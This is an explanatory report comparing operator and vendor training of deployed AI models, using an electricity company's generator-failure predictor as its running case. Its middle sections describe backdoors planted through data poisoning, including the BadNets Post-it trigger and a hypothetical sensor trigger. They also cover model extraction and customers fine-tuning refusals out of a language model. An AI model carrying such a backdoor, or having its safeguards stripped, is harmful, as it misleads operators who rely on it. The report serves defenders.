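# Who should train a deployed AI model, its operator or its vendor: security and trust

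## The parties, the stages of training and the possible arrangements

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm compares the model's answers with the right ones and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. Once training stops, the weights are the model for most practical purposes, so anyone who has them can run, copy or alter it.

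Many organisations that rely on a model did not train it. An operator is the organisation that runs the model in its own service and bears the consequences of its errors. It can take a ready-made model from a vendor, pay the vendor to adapt one, or do the training itself on its own machines. The choice determines who sees the operator's data, who holds the weights, who could tamper with the model, and who has to keep it accurate and safe afterwards.

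*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on the problem, describes just two parties, a "user" who wants a model and a "trainer" who produces it, and examines what a dishonest trainer could get past the user. The two roles were split at the time because of cost, as training took weeks on many processors and few businesses owned enough of them. Two days before the deadline of the field's largest conference in 2017, the price of renting one Amazon machine with 16 graphics chips rose to $144 an hour, the maximum possible.

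### A generator that might fail

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government agencies for cyber security, wrote guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in industrial control systems. One example in it is a fictional electricity company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The model would learn from the company's own past sensor readings and maintenance records, and the company would consider the project a success if downtime fell by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The agencies warn that the company could replace equipment too early, though a missed failure would presumably cost more.

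Vendors sell models trained on a customer's own data. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has offered a service called Lookout for Equipment, in which a customer uploads a machine's history and gets a custom model that draws on up to 300 sensors. The customer needs little knowledge of machine learning. AWS tells customers to train a separate model for each machine, because normal readings depend on the machine's age, its surroundings, its sensors and the people who run it. If that is right, someone has to train a model on this company's own records, and the company has to decide who.

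CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models, such as a failure predictor, close to the machinery, and large language models, which read and write text, in the business offices. The company could well want both, using a language model to read its engineers' repair notes. A language model costs far more than a failure predictor, and some of the dangers people discuss apply only to language models.

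### From raw data to a running model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages, from data collection to updates after release. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so more than one party may have trained a given model.

Someone first has to collect and clean the data. This is text from across the internet for a language model, and sensor histories for the predictor, with each stretch labeled according to whether the generator failed within the following 30 days.

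Base training, or pre-training, comes next and uses most of the computing power. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the trainer looks for weights Θ* such that

$$\Theta^* = \underset{\Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the model with weights Θ, $x_i$ is one of S training inputs (say, a week of readings), $z_i$ is the right answer for that input, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. For a language model, the right answer is the next piece of the text. Nobody has a practical way to solve this problem exactly for a large model. Trainers use approximate methods that start from random weights and take the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data will usually produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with either run. An operator who receives trained weights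 therefore has no single correct set to compare them with.

A training run takes in data, code, random numbers and computing power, and produces weights, usually along with checkpoints (copies of the weights from earlier in the run) and logs. An attacker can interfere through several of these inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, lists control of the training data, the weights and the source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, and also mentions the random number generator.

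Few developers show all of this. Most developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, publish the final weights and little of what went into them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) showed all of it in *Olmo 3*, releasing the data, code, checkpoints and training logs along with the final weights of their language models. The larger model has 32 billion weights. Its base training took about 47 days and the later stages about 9, on up to 1,024 graphics chips. The initial phase alone covered 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At $2 per chip-hour, the run comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the training method. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

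Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The electricity company might start with a model already trained on sensor records from many generators and continue training it on records from its own. This takes far less computing than training from scratch. Gu and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning the image models of 2017 would take a few hours on a single graphics chip.

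Safety training uses much the same techniques for a different end. The developer of a language model shows it examples of good answers, then rewards the outputs that people prefer, so that it refuses harmful requests and stays within its instructions. Because this too is only an adjustment of weights, later fine-tuning can undo it. The failure predictor has nothing to refuse and needs no such training. (Industrial engineers use "safety" for something else, the physical safety of plant and people, and a predictor certainly bears on that.)

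To deploy a model, developers combine it with other software into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system with a chat window, filters and web access built around GPT-5 and other models. The company's predictor needs a feed of live readings and a screen that shows alarms. Models also drift, meaning that they lose accuracy as new data diverge from their training data, for instance after the company changes how it runs the generator. Somebody then has to retrain the model on newer records, so whoever does the training needs repeated access to the data.

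### Five arrangements

CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish between buying a system, building one and customising one with a vendor. Splitting customisation by who does the work and where gives the electricity company five possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the base model | Who sees the company's data | Who runs the training | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made vendor model | Vendor | Nobody outside the company for training; the vendor sees live readings if it hosts the model | Vendor, on other data | Vendor, and sometimes also the company in a locked product |
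| Vendor's fine-tuning service | Vendor | Company and vendor | Vendor, on its own machines | Vendor |
| Vendor staff training on the company's premises | Vendor | Company, and the vendor's staff while they work there | Vendor's staff, on the company's machines | Company; the contract decides whether the vendor keeps a copy |
| Company fine-tunes an open-weight model | An outside developer | Company only | Outside developer for the base model, company for the fine-tuning | Company holds the customised weights; anyone can hold the base weights |
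| Company trains from scratch | Nobody | Company only | Company | Company |

Real contracts don't always fit a single row. A vendor may let a customer download the weights of its customised model, or may install a ready-made product that sends data back to the vendor. A small engineering team could probably train the company's predictor from scratch, since it covers only a few hundred sensors. Training the company's language model from scratch would cost at least as much as Olmo 3 did, and few electricity companies have a reason to spend that much.

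The last column matters when a vendor changes its plans. AWS closed Lookout for Equipment to new customers on 7 October 2025, according to its *Preserve access and explore alternatives for Amazon Lookout for Equipment*. After 7 October 2026, existing customers can no longer reach the service's console or resources, according to AWS's *Amazon Lookout for Equipment*. A company that had trained a model there for each of its generators would still have its sensor records, but it would need a new model for every generator.

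### Where the model runs, where training happens and what the vendor learns

Calling a model "local" or "cloud" often conflates three things that can vary independently: where it runs, where it was trained, and whether the vendor uses the operator's data to improve its own products. A vendor can train the predictor in its own data centre and then install it in the power station with no outside connection. Every live reading then stays in the plant, but the historical records used for training have already left it. The operator can also do the reverse, training the model on its own machines and running it on a rented cloud server.

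Where a model runs does not determine whether its vendor learns from its use. A model that runs inside the plant can still send readings back to the vendor, and a vendor that hosts everything may have promised never to train on the operator's data. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to address this in an explicit data usage policy that covers the data's location, transmission, encryption and storage. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

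If the company's engineers write the code and start the job on a server the company rents from a cloud provider, the company runs the training. But the provider could in principle read the data or alter the weights, unless special hardware shields the job from it.

### What it means to trust the other party

Here, one party trusts another when the other's error, malice or compromise could cause it harm that it would not detect. Compromise means that an outsider has taken control of the other party's machines or people. Trust in this sense measures exposure, so the electricity company trusts a scrupulous vendor and a crooked one equally if it could not detect harm from either. A vendor's engineer might mix up two sensor channels, a disgruntled employee might make the predictor ignore one kind of fault, or an intruder might edit the training files. In any of these cases, the company could receive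 a model that passes its acceptance test and fails later.

In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user holds back some labelled data, measures the model's accuracy on it and rejects the model if its accuracy is below a target. This sensible test catches a poor model but can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model. Anyone who knows the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor, can call up that behaviour. Their backdoored street-sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than one percentage point, so testing it on held-back pictures without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor.

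In the power station, the trigger might be an odd run of values on one sensor channel that makes the predictor classify the machine as healthy. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack on a predictive model requires control of the live inputs as well as of the training. In a guarded plant, getting the pattern into the readings may well be harder than tampering with the training.

The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means corrupting a model by inserting or altering training data. (Vassilev and colleagues also use the word for direct tampering with the weights.) Poisoning can also make a model worse without planting a backdoor. An outsider can poison a model by slipping false records into the company's archive, even if the company trains the model honestly. A dishonest trainer has more options, such as changing the algorithm's settings or writing the weights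 by hand.

Models tend to memorise particular training examples in their weights, and someone with access to the model may be able to recover them. CISA and ASD's ACSC raise this concern about voltages, temperatures, pressures and flow rates. These data are normally short-lived, but training can preserve them in statistical form for much longer, and they can reveal intellectual property and patterns of activity. A party that receives the weights may therefore also receive some of the training data.

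### What each party fears

Many of the company's fears about the vendor concern data. The vendor might train on the company's records for the benefit of other customers, or let staff access them remotely from another country, whose government can give the vendor orders. The company also has reason to worry that the vendor might hide something in the model, withdraw it, or keep quiet after finding that it gives bad advice. If the product needs a permanent connection to the vendor, anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems has a path into the plant's network.

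The vendor worries most about the weights, which are often its most valuable property. Once they are on the customer's machines, the vendor can no longer prevent copying by technical means alone. Keeping the weights on its own machines helps only partly, since a customer can send a hosted model many queries and train an imitation on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this model extraction, and note that it can't produce an exact copy but can produce a model with similar performance. Customers may also fine-tune a language model to remove its refusals. And if the customer's records contain errors or poisoned data, the resulting model still carries the vendor's name.

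Outsiders threaten both the operator and the vendor. They can publish a malicious base model and wait for someone to build on it, or tamper with a software library that the training code uses. Some large training sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains and change what they serve. Outsiders can also steal data, which takes less ingenuity. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that plant data gathered in one place can help an attacker target the machinery more precisely. That danger exists whether the operator or the vendor holds the data.

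## The case for training by the vendor

Supporters of vendor training argue that training a model well takes skilled staff and computing equipment that most operators don't have. A vendor that trains for all its customers can test a model thoroughly, and can repair or withdraw it for all of them when something goes wrong. Each customer then has a single party to hold responsible. The weights are also stored in fewer places, so thieves have fewer chances to steal them.

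### Skill and computing power

ITPro's *Want to build your own frontier AI model?* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told a conference audience that most businesses can't afford to build a leading model from scratch. The electricity company's realistic alternative to a vendor is therefore to fine-tune an open-weight model, and the case for choosing the vendor over that option depends mostly on skill.

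An inexperienced team may continue a model's base training on only its own documents. According to AWS, the model may then lose general abilities as it learns the new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AWS's remedy is to mix the customer's data with data Amazon has selected for training its own models. An operator could do the same with an open-weight model only if the developer had published the training data, as with Olmo 3.

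Training a large language model also requires many graphics chips working together. Adapting the code for this takes highly specialised skills, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* lists memory management and fault recovery among the other tasks, and attributes most of the engineering difficulty to this work. Even Jeremy Howard, who wrote an influential early paper on fine-tuning, said in 2023 that he still didn't know how to do it properly and had found nobody who felt they did, presumably including people at vendors, according to Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*.

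Vendors at least get more practice at training models. Mistral AI, a French developer, advertises more than 100 custom models in production, while an operator might train two or three. But AWS and Mistral both sell services that address the difficulty they describe, which makes their accounts somewhat less credible. The argument for training by the vendor is also much weaker for the failure predictor, which the company's own engineers could probably train without a cluster of graphics chips.

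### What the operator would have to do, and who answers for the result

If the company declines the vendor and fine-tunes a language model itself to read its repair notes, it needs at least two people who understand the training code, since one will eventually leave. They have to build a test from the company's own notes, have engineers check its answer key, and rerun it whenever the model or the data change. Someone has to watch for newly discovered flaws in the base model and the software libraries, then retrain, retest and reinstall. If the model overlooks a note about a cracked bearing, someone has to find out whether the data, the weights or the surrounding software caused the error. The team can go back to an earlier version only if it kept the earlier weights.

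Hiring a vendor still leaves the customer with much of this work. When AWS's consultants build an AI system for a customer, AWS's terms of May 2026 make the customer solely responsible for testing, deploying and maintaining it. The customer decides whether the system is ready for use, manages the logs and must keep AWS staff out of its live systems. If the customer complains in writing within 90 days about poor work by the consultants, AWS will either redo the work or refund the fee. The AI company Thinking Machines rents out a training service called Tinker, and its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) exclude any liability to the customer for the creation of fine-tuned models.

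Standard contracts therefore make one party considerably less responsible for the result than the argument claims, though they do assign it some responsibility. AWS's terms of August 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas, list models from Nova Forge, its customisation service, among the generative AI services that AWS indemnifies, so it accepts some of the legal risk of their output. This promise would probably not help a company whose generator burned out, because a failure predictor generates no text or pictures. Large customers may be able to negotiate something better, since Thinking Machines lets a separate enterprise agreement override its standard terms.

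### Testing, patching and recall

OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to developers on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. OpenAI hosts the models, so it could repair them for all its customers at once. OpenAI's *Changelog* advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations and retry any affected work. If each customer had installed its own copy, some would probably have kept using the faulty version for months.

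But the bug had also reached all those customers at once, which is the most serious objection to relying on one vendor. Vendors can reply that a skilled team makes fewer mistakes, and that with many customers, someone will notice a mistake sooner. This reply works well where the damage from separate failures adds up, but less well where failures make each other worse.

As an invented example, suppose 20 electricity companies use failure predictors, and each predictor has a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. The expected number of companies with a flawed predictor is 0.2, whether they share one model or have 20 independent ones. But if they share a model, there is a 1% chance that all 20 have the flaw at once, whereas the chance that 20 independent models are all flawed is 0.01²⁰, which is effectively zero. If the vendor's skill cuts the shared model's chance of a flaw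 to 0.2%, the expected number falls to 0.04, but there is still a 0.2% chance that all 20 companies are affected at once.

An electricity grid can cover for one lost generator far more easily than for 20, so a regulator might reasonably prefer the higher rate of scattered failures. For software that reads repair notes, the lower failure rate probably matters more. The operators' failures would also be less scattered than the comparison assumes, because 20 companies that fine-tune the same open-weight model will share any flaws it started with.

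Central repair also requires that the vendor can reach the model. If the vendor trains a predictor and installs it in a power station with no outside connection, it can't patch or recall that copy on its own. The ease of patching is therefore a stronger argument for hosting by the vendor than for training by the vendor. Customisation can also make central repair harder. A repair to shared software, such as the code that encodes images, may help all customised models. A flaw in the base weights is harder to fix, because the vendor may have to fine-tune each customer's model again, using data that it may have promised to delete.

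A vendor that hosts a model can also withdraw it quickly if it turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its usual notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. But a vendor can also withdraw a service because it no longer wants to run it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

In 2025 OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses, and compared it to having a suit tailored. On 7 May 2026 it told developers that it was winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service, through which customers could train and use customised models on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI closed the service in steps:

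| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else, including active customers |

OpenAI's stated reason, in an email that Sawers quotes, was that fewer uses now require fine-tuning, because newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and are now cheaper and faster to prompt. OpenAI also said that it would add no new models or features to the service in the meantime.

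OpenAI's reason partly supports the case for training by the vendor. An operator that hired a training team in 2024 to make a model follow its report format might have found by 2026 that a newer general model could do so from written instructions. A vendor with thousands of customers is well placed to notice such a change. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks that fine-tuning works but is too expensive and risky compared with the alternatives. Other vendors may disagree. Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models in May 2026, and customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon.

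Customers who already have a customised model can use it until OpenAI shuts down the base model it was built on. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the last day for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, among others. OpenAI then announced on 14 October that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every model that customers had made from them. A developer's tally in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, suggests that these four were the last base models open to fine-tuning. If so, a customer that finishes a training job on 5 January, the last day to start one, will be able to use the resulting model for nine days.

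These customers also got only three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy promises at least six for generally available models, with an exception for safety and compliance. In May, a customer had asked in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether the money spent on a model based on GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another participant expected six months' warning.

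OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. A customer that moves to it has to use prompts to recover whatever its old model learned from training, and then test the result. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and refers them to its sales team.

A customised model can stay available after its base model retires. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, and under its June 2026 schedule, it retired the ordinary version of GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 but kept customers' fine-tuned versions running until 14 October 2027. This was little help to customers leaving OpenAI. Microsoft had earlier invited them to bring their training data and fine-tune again on its platform, but under the June schedule newcomers could start training on GPT-4.1 only until the ordinary version retired, which was the day OpenAI announced its own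 shutdown.

An operator that held its own weights would not have faced these dates. Its model would still have aged, but the operator could have chosen when to replace it.

### Who may take the weights away

Several vendors still sold deeper customisation in 2026, though they differed on whether customers could take the resulting model elsewhere. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* lets a customer start from an early checkpoint of Amazon's Nova models, mix its own data into the later training, and reward the model for good answers in the customer's own software. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, reports that its customised Nova model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, by 20 percentage points on one coding measure and 16 on another. These figures come from a testimonial on a sales page, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025. Still, GlobalFoundries wanted a model that could work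 with its private code, which is unlikely to be in any general model's training data, so OpenAI's reason for abandoning fine-tuning may not apply here.

AWS hosts the customised models, and Info-Tech Research Group, an analyst firm, notes that AWS's documentation describes no way to export the weights. Customers must contact AWS support to remove customised Nova models from AWS-managed storage, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs*. An electricity company that built its repair-note reader this way would be exposed to the same kind of withdrawal as OpenAI's customers.

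One argument for keeping the weights with the vendor is security. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that people can do many kinds of research through a training service without direct access to the weights, so a developer could give fewer people that access and lower the risk of theft. This mainly protects a vendor's secret base model, not an open-weight one.

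Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, works largely with open-weight models. The customer writes a short program that supplies the data and defines the loss, and runs it on an ordinary computer. Thinking Machines does the heavy calculation on its own graphics chips and sends back the results. It uses LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Customers can download their trained weights and use them elsewhere, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. The customer gets much of the vendor's engineering skill without giving up the model, though it still sends its data to the vendor.

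The contract covers less than the documentation does. It applies only to "Available Weights", meaning open models that Thinking Machines has designated for download and the customer's modifications to them. The company's own models are excluded unless it agrees in writing. Thinking Machines may change or end the service without notice. After termination, it will make reasonable efforts to keep stored weights available for 30 days, unless it ended the contract because the customer broke the rules. A prudent customer would therefore download every version as soon as training finishes.

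Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026 and posted its full weights publicly. Customers can fine-tune Inkling on Tinker. But Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) attaches conditions to weights the company releases and to any modified version, so a customer that downloads its customised Inkling is still bound by those conditions.

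Mistral gives the customer more control, at least in its advertising. Its *Introducing Forge*, from March 2026, offers companies models that "remain under their control" and run on their own infrastructure. It suggests that manufacturers train on operational data and maintenance records, which is close to what the electricity company wants to do. Mistral charges licence fees and also sends its own scientists to work with customers, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. Some of those customers are hedge funds that never expose their code to cloud services. A company that runs the model on its own machines would normally have the weights there. Mistral's announcement doesn't specify whether the customer may keep using them once the licence ends, so the electricity company would want the right to do so written into the contract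 before training starts.

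## The case for training by the operator

People who favour training by the operator think that whoever bears the consequences of a model's errors should also control the model. An operator that trains on its own machines keeps its sensitive records in-house, so no vendor can use them to learn about its business. Nobody else can change the model without the operator's knowledge. The operator can also inspect the model, freeze it at a trusted version and rebuild it if something is wrong.

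Suppose the electricity company has trained its own failure predictor, which then misses a cracked bearing. If the engineers kept the weights of every version, they can rerun the one that was in use that day. They can also check the records it learned from, and may find that someone entered an earlier failure under the wrong date, which they can correct before training again. With a vendor's hosted model, the company would have to ask the vendor to do all this, and the vendor may no longer have the old version.

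Freezing a model's weights makes problems easier to trace. If false alarms double in March and the weights haven't changed since January, the cause must be in the generator, the sensors or the surrounding software. A company using a hosted model would also have to ask whether the vendor had changed something, as OpenAI accidentally did with its image bug in September 2026.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that predictive models and language models are often opaque, so the engineers could inspect every weight and still not know why the predictor raised an alarm. Inspection is therefore useful mainly for the data, the code and the logs.

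Only part of this case depends on the operator training the model. The operator needs only a copy of the weights to freeze a model, and a vendor could supply that. Rebuilding the model requires the data, the code and people who know how to use them.

### Nadella's reverse information paradox

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a widely read version of the argument in "The Reverse Information Paradox", an essay he posted on X on 12 July 2026. According to PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026), which quotes the essay at length, he starts from a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962 when explaining why free markets invest too little in research. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it, the buyer already has it and doesn't need to pay. For example, an engineer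 who has worked out why a generator keeps failing can hardly prove it to the owner without revealing the answer. Patents partly solve this problem by letting inventors disclose an idea and still charge for its use.

Nadella reverses this, so that the buyer gives knowledge away. A company has to tell a model about its business to get good answers, and has to tell it more to get better ones. The company therefore gives up know-how as well as money.

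The know-how leaks out through what Nadella calls "exhaust", meaning the prompts people write, the tools AI agents use during tasks, and especially the corrections people make when the model is wrong. A correction is valuable because it records expert knowledge that the model lacks. If an engineer dismisses the predictor's alarm with a note that this bearing always runs hot after a restart, the vendor could learn from that note what the company took years to find out.

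Nadella argues that the vendor learns more and more about the customer, while the customer finds out very little about what the vendor has learned. If only one side learns, the economic value ends up with whoever owns the learning infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that some executives fear vendors will eventually build products that compete with their customers' own.

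Nadella's remedy is a "trust boundary" around a company's data, tests, corrections and customised weights. Nothing crosses it without the company's consent. Inside it, the company writes its own tests of what counts as a good answer and trains or tunes models on its real work. It keeps the software that coordinates its models independent of any one of them, so the company can keep working if a vendor withdraws a model. It then uses what it learns from running the models in the next round of training.

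That last step makes the essay an argument for training as well as for secrecy. A company that runs a ready-made model offline keeps its corrections private, but the model doesn't improve from them unless someone trains it on them. Nadella wants the company to control that training.

The analogy with Arrow is weaker than it looks. In Arrow's case, disclosure completes the transfer because a person who has seen a secret can't unlearn it. A hosted model, however, can answer a prompt without any change to its weights. The vendor gains the knowledge only if it keeps the data and then trains on it or studies it, and a contract can forbid both. The dispute is therefore about what vendors do with the data and whether a customer can check.

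Nadella also doesn't estimate how much value companies lose this way or cite research that measures it, as PPC Land points out. The loss surely varies a lot. A hedge fund's trading rules lose their value once rivals have them. Electricity companies in different regions barely compete, and serious generator failures are probably rare enough that each company would gain from a predictor trained on everyone's corrections.

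### The vendors' reply and Microsoft's interest

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they don't train their models on business customers' data unless the customer opts in, according to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*. *AI value chain* (2026), a document on Shisa AI's blog, reports that all four major providers make this promise in their contracts, and that no public evidence contradicted it as of July 2026. This is somewhat reassuring, but a provider could still break its promise secretly, because outsiders rarely see what goes into a training run.

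The promise also does not cover everything Nadella calls exhaust. Both vendors collect metadata, or records of how a customer uses the model. C Spire, an American telecoms company, has contracts that stop both vendors from training on its data but let them collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this includes which applications the models connect to, and complains that neither vendor clearly explains what it collects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

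Accounts of what OpenAI does with metadata are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI uses it only to understand how people use its services. But 李, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models. If Chen meant business customers' metadata, Nadella is at least partly right about OpenAI, even if the company has never trained on customers' documents.

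A vendor's promise not to train on customer data may also not cover feedback. When the software company HubSpot connected its customer database to Claude, the documentation said that Anthropic wouldn't train on the shared data except in certain cases, such as when customers choose to give feedback. Such feedback is close to the corrections that worry Nadella most. An engineer who submits a comment on a bad answer might be giving Anthropic that kind of knowledge, while a correction made during a conversation is presumably still covered by the promise.

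Microsoft has an obvious commercial interest here, because it sells the private cloud environments and coordinating software that Nadella recommends (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). Its Copilot assistant also has extensive access to customers' email and files. In a 2024 survey cited in The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*, about half of the data chiefs had paused or restricted Copilot over similar fears. Microsoft has also reportedly offered at least one large OpenAI customer a system on private servers, at a cost of millions of dollars over several years.

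But Microsoft has put billions into OpenAI and announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, so Nadella is also criticising companies in which it has a large stake. Alex Karp, whom the essay quotes, has a simpler interest because he runs Palantir, which promises that its software will let companies use any model without exposing what makes them distinctive.

This affects the remedy, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Nadella recommends training inside the "tenant boundary", which in cloud computing means the customer's own partition of a provider's machines. An electricity company that followed his advice on Microsoft's cloud would keep its corrections away from the model's developer but entrust them to Microsoft.

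Nadella also finds it ironic that vendors claim a right to train on public data but restrict distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. This restriction could affect the electricity company, which might want to have a leading model summarise 10,000 old repair notes, check a sample, and train a small model of its own on the summaries. The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation* reports that both companies ban the practice in their terms of service, mainly with Chinese developers in mind. The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella says Anthropic's Claude Fable restrictions 'don't make sense'* describes Anthropic's rule as being about competing models. A model that reads repair notes hardly competes with Claude, but the company should have a lawyer read the terms before it starts.

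### What the agencies tell industrial operators

The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with their partners in December 2025 is a useful check on Nadella's argument because the agencies aren't selling a product. They discuss buying a system, building one in house and customising one with a vendor, and they credit only building in house with "complete control" over design and implementation. But they don't prescribe it. They tell operators to weigh the trade-offs, to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to consider whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system at all. A small electricity company might lack that capacity, which would rule out training its own model.

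The agencies come closer to supporting training by the operator in their advice on data. They want an operator to keep its training data within its control and to know where the data is stored, who can view or change it, and how vendors get access, especially from abroad. They advise against sharing sensitive data with models that outsiders host. Network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents need the most protection, because they stay useful to an attacker for years.

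The agencies warn that a trained model may preserve sensor readings in statistical form. If the vendor keeps the weights, it may therefore still hold some of the company's data even after deleting the records as its contract requires. An operator that trains its own model has to guard the weights as carefully as the training records.

"Within the organisation's control" is looser than "on the organisation's premises". The agencies leave room for a vendor to do the training if the contract and the access rules are strict enough, and they spend much of the guidance on what operators should demand from vendors. Besides a data usage policy and the option of running on site, the demands include:

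- details in the contract of every AI feature in a product
- a list of the product's software components, with the origin of its models and where they are hosted
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a way for the operator to switch AI features off

The agencies also recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system never has a standing connection into the plant. The electricity company could then send a vendor its sensor histories for training without giving anyone who breaks into the vendor a path to the generators, although it would still have disclosed the histories. An attacker reaching the generators through the vendor is one of the more frightening dangers of using one, but that danger depends much more on how the company builds its network than on who trains the model.

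### What three organisations did

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping 30 days of usage logs for Fable, its flagship model, to detect misuse. Several large customers objected. The details below come from a single September article, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, which most other coverage of their reactions relays.

Northrop Grumman, an American aerospace and defence company, runs open-weight models on servers with no outside connection. 李 says this practice is long-standing, so the June change can't have caused it. The company also runs some outside vendors' models on its own servers. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug manufacturer, lets employees use Claude for public and generic material but bans them from entering proprietary data.

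The third organisation is a large US utility that the reports don't name, so its story is the hardest to check. It had planned to test whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure, but dropped the test when Anthropic refused to make an irrevocable promise to retain none of its data. A promise that the vendor can withdraw leaves the customer as dependent on the vendor as before. The utility still uses Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. CISA and ASD's ACSC would presumably have objected to the plan whatever the data terms, since they say language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in industrial plants.

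Reportedly, none of the three trains its own model. Northrop Grumman controls where its models run, and the other two control what their employees type. Their choices are decent evidence that large organisations worry about exposing data to vendors, but they provide little evidence about whether operators should do the training. Nvidia is a closer example because it uses its own Nemotron models for sensitive work such as monitoring its supply chain. But Nvidia also makes the chips and develops models for others, so it is not a typical operator.

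Some security specialists think the reaction to the logs is overblown. John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, compares it with the early outcry over cloud storage, which faded as companies got used to it. Even he recommends running open-weight models on local machines for data too sensitive to log, and says his own firm does this for particularly sensitive work.

### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

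A vendor that hosts a model can also decide what its customers may do with it. In early 2026 Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract with the US defence department, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of US citizens and autonomous lethal weapons. On 24 February, defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the department's terms. Thirteen minutes after the deadline, he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to cut ties with it. The department had never before used that label against an American company, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*.

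The department held that a private contractor can't dictate how its tools are used for national security. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, accused Amodei of wanting to personally control the US military. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American soldiers and civilians, as The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports. It also argued that surveillance law hasn't kept up with what AI can do with publicly available data. According to press accounts that The Decoder summarises, the final obstacle was the department's wish to analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and browsing histories.

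OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours. It agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but negotiated the right to build in technical safeguards, run the models only in the cloud and place its engineers alongside government staff. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) calls the conditions functionally identical to Anthropic's. The Decoder disagrees, because OpenAI asked for human "responsibility" for the use of force while Anthropic had asked for human "oversight", and people can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired. In either case, the department got another supplier that keeps some control over the model.

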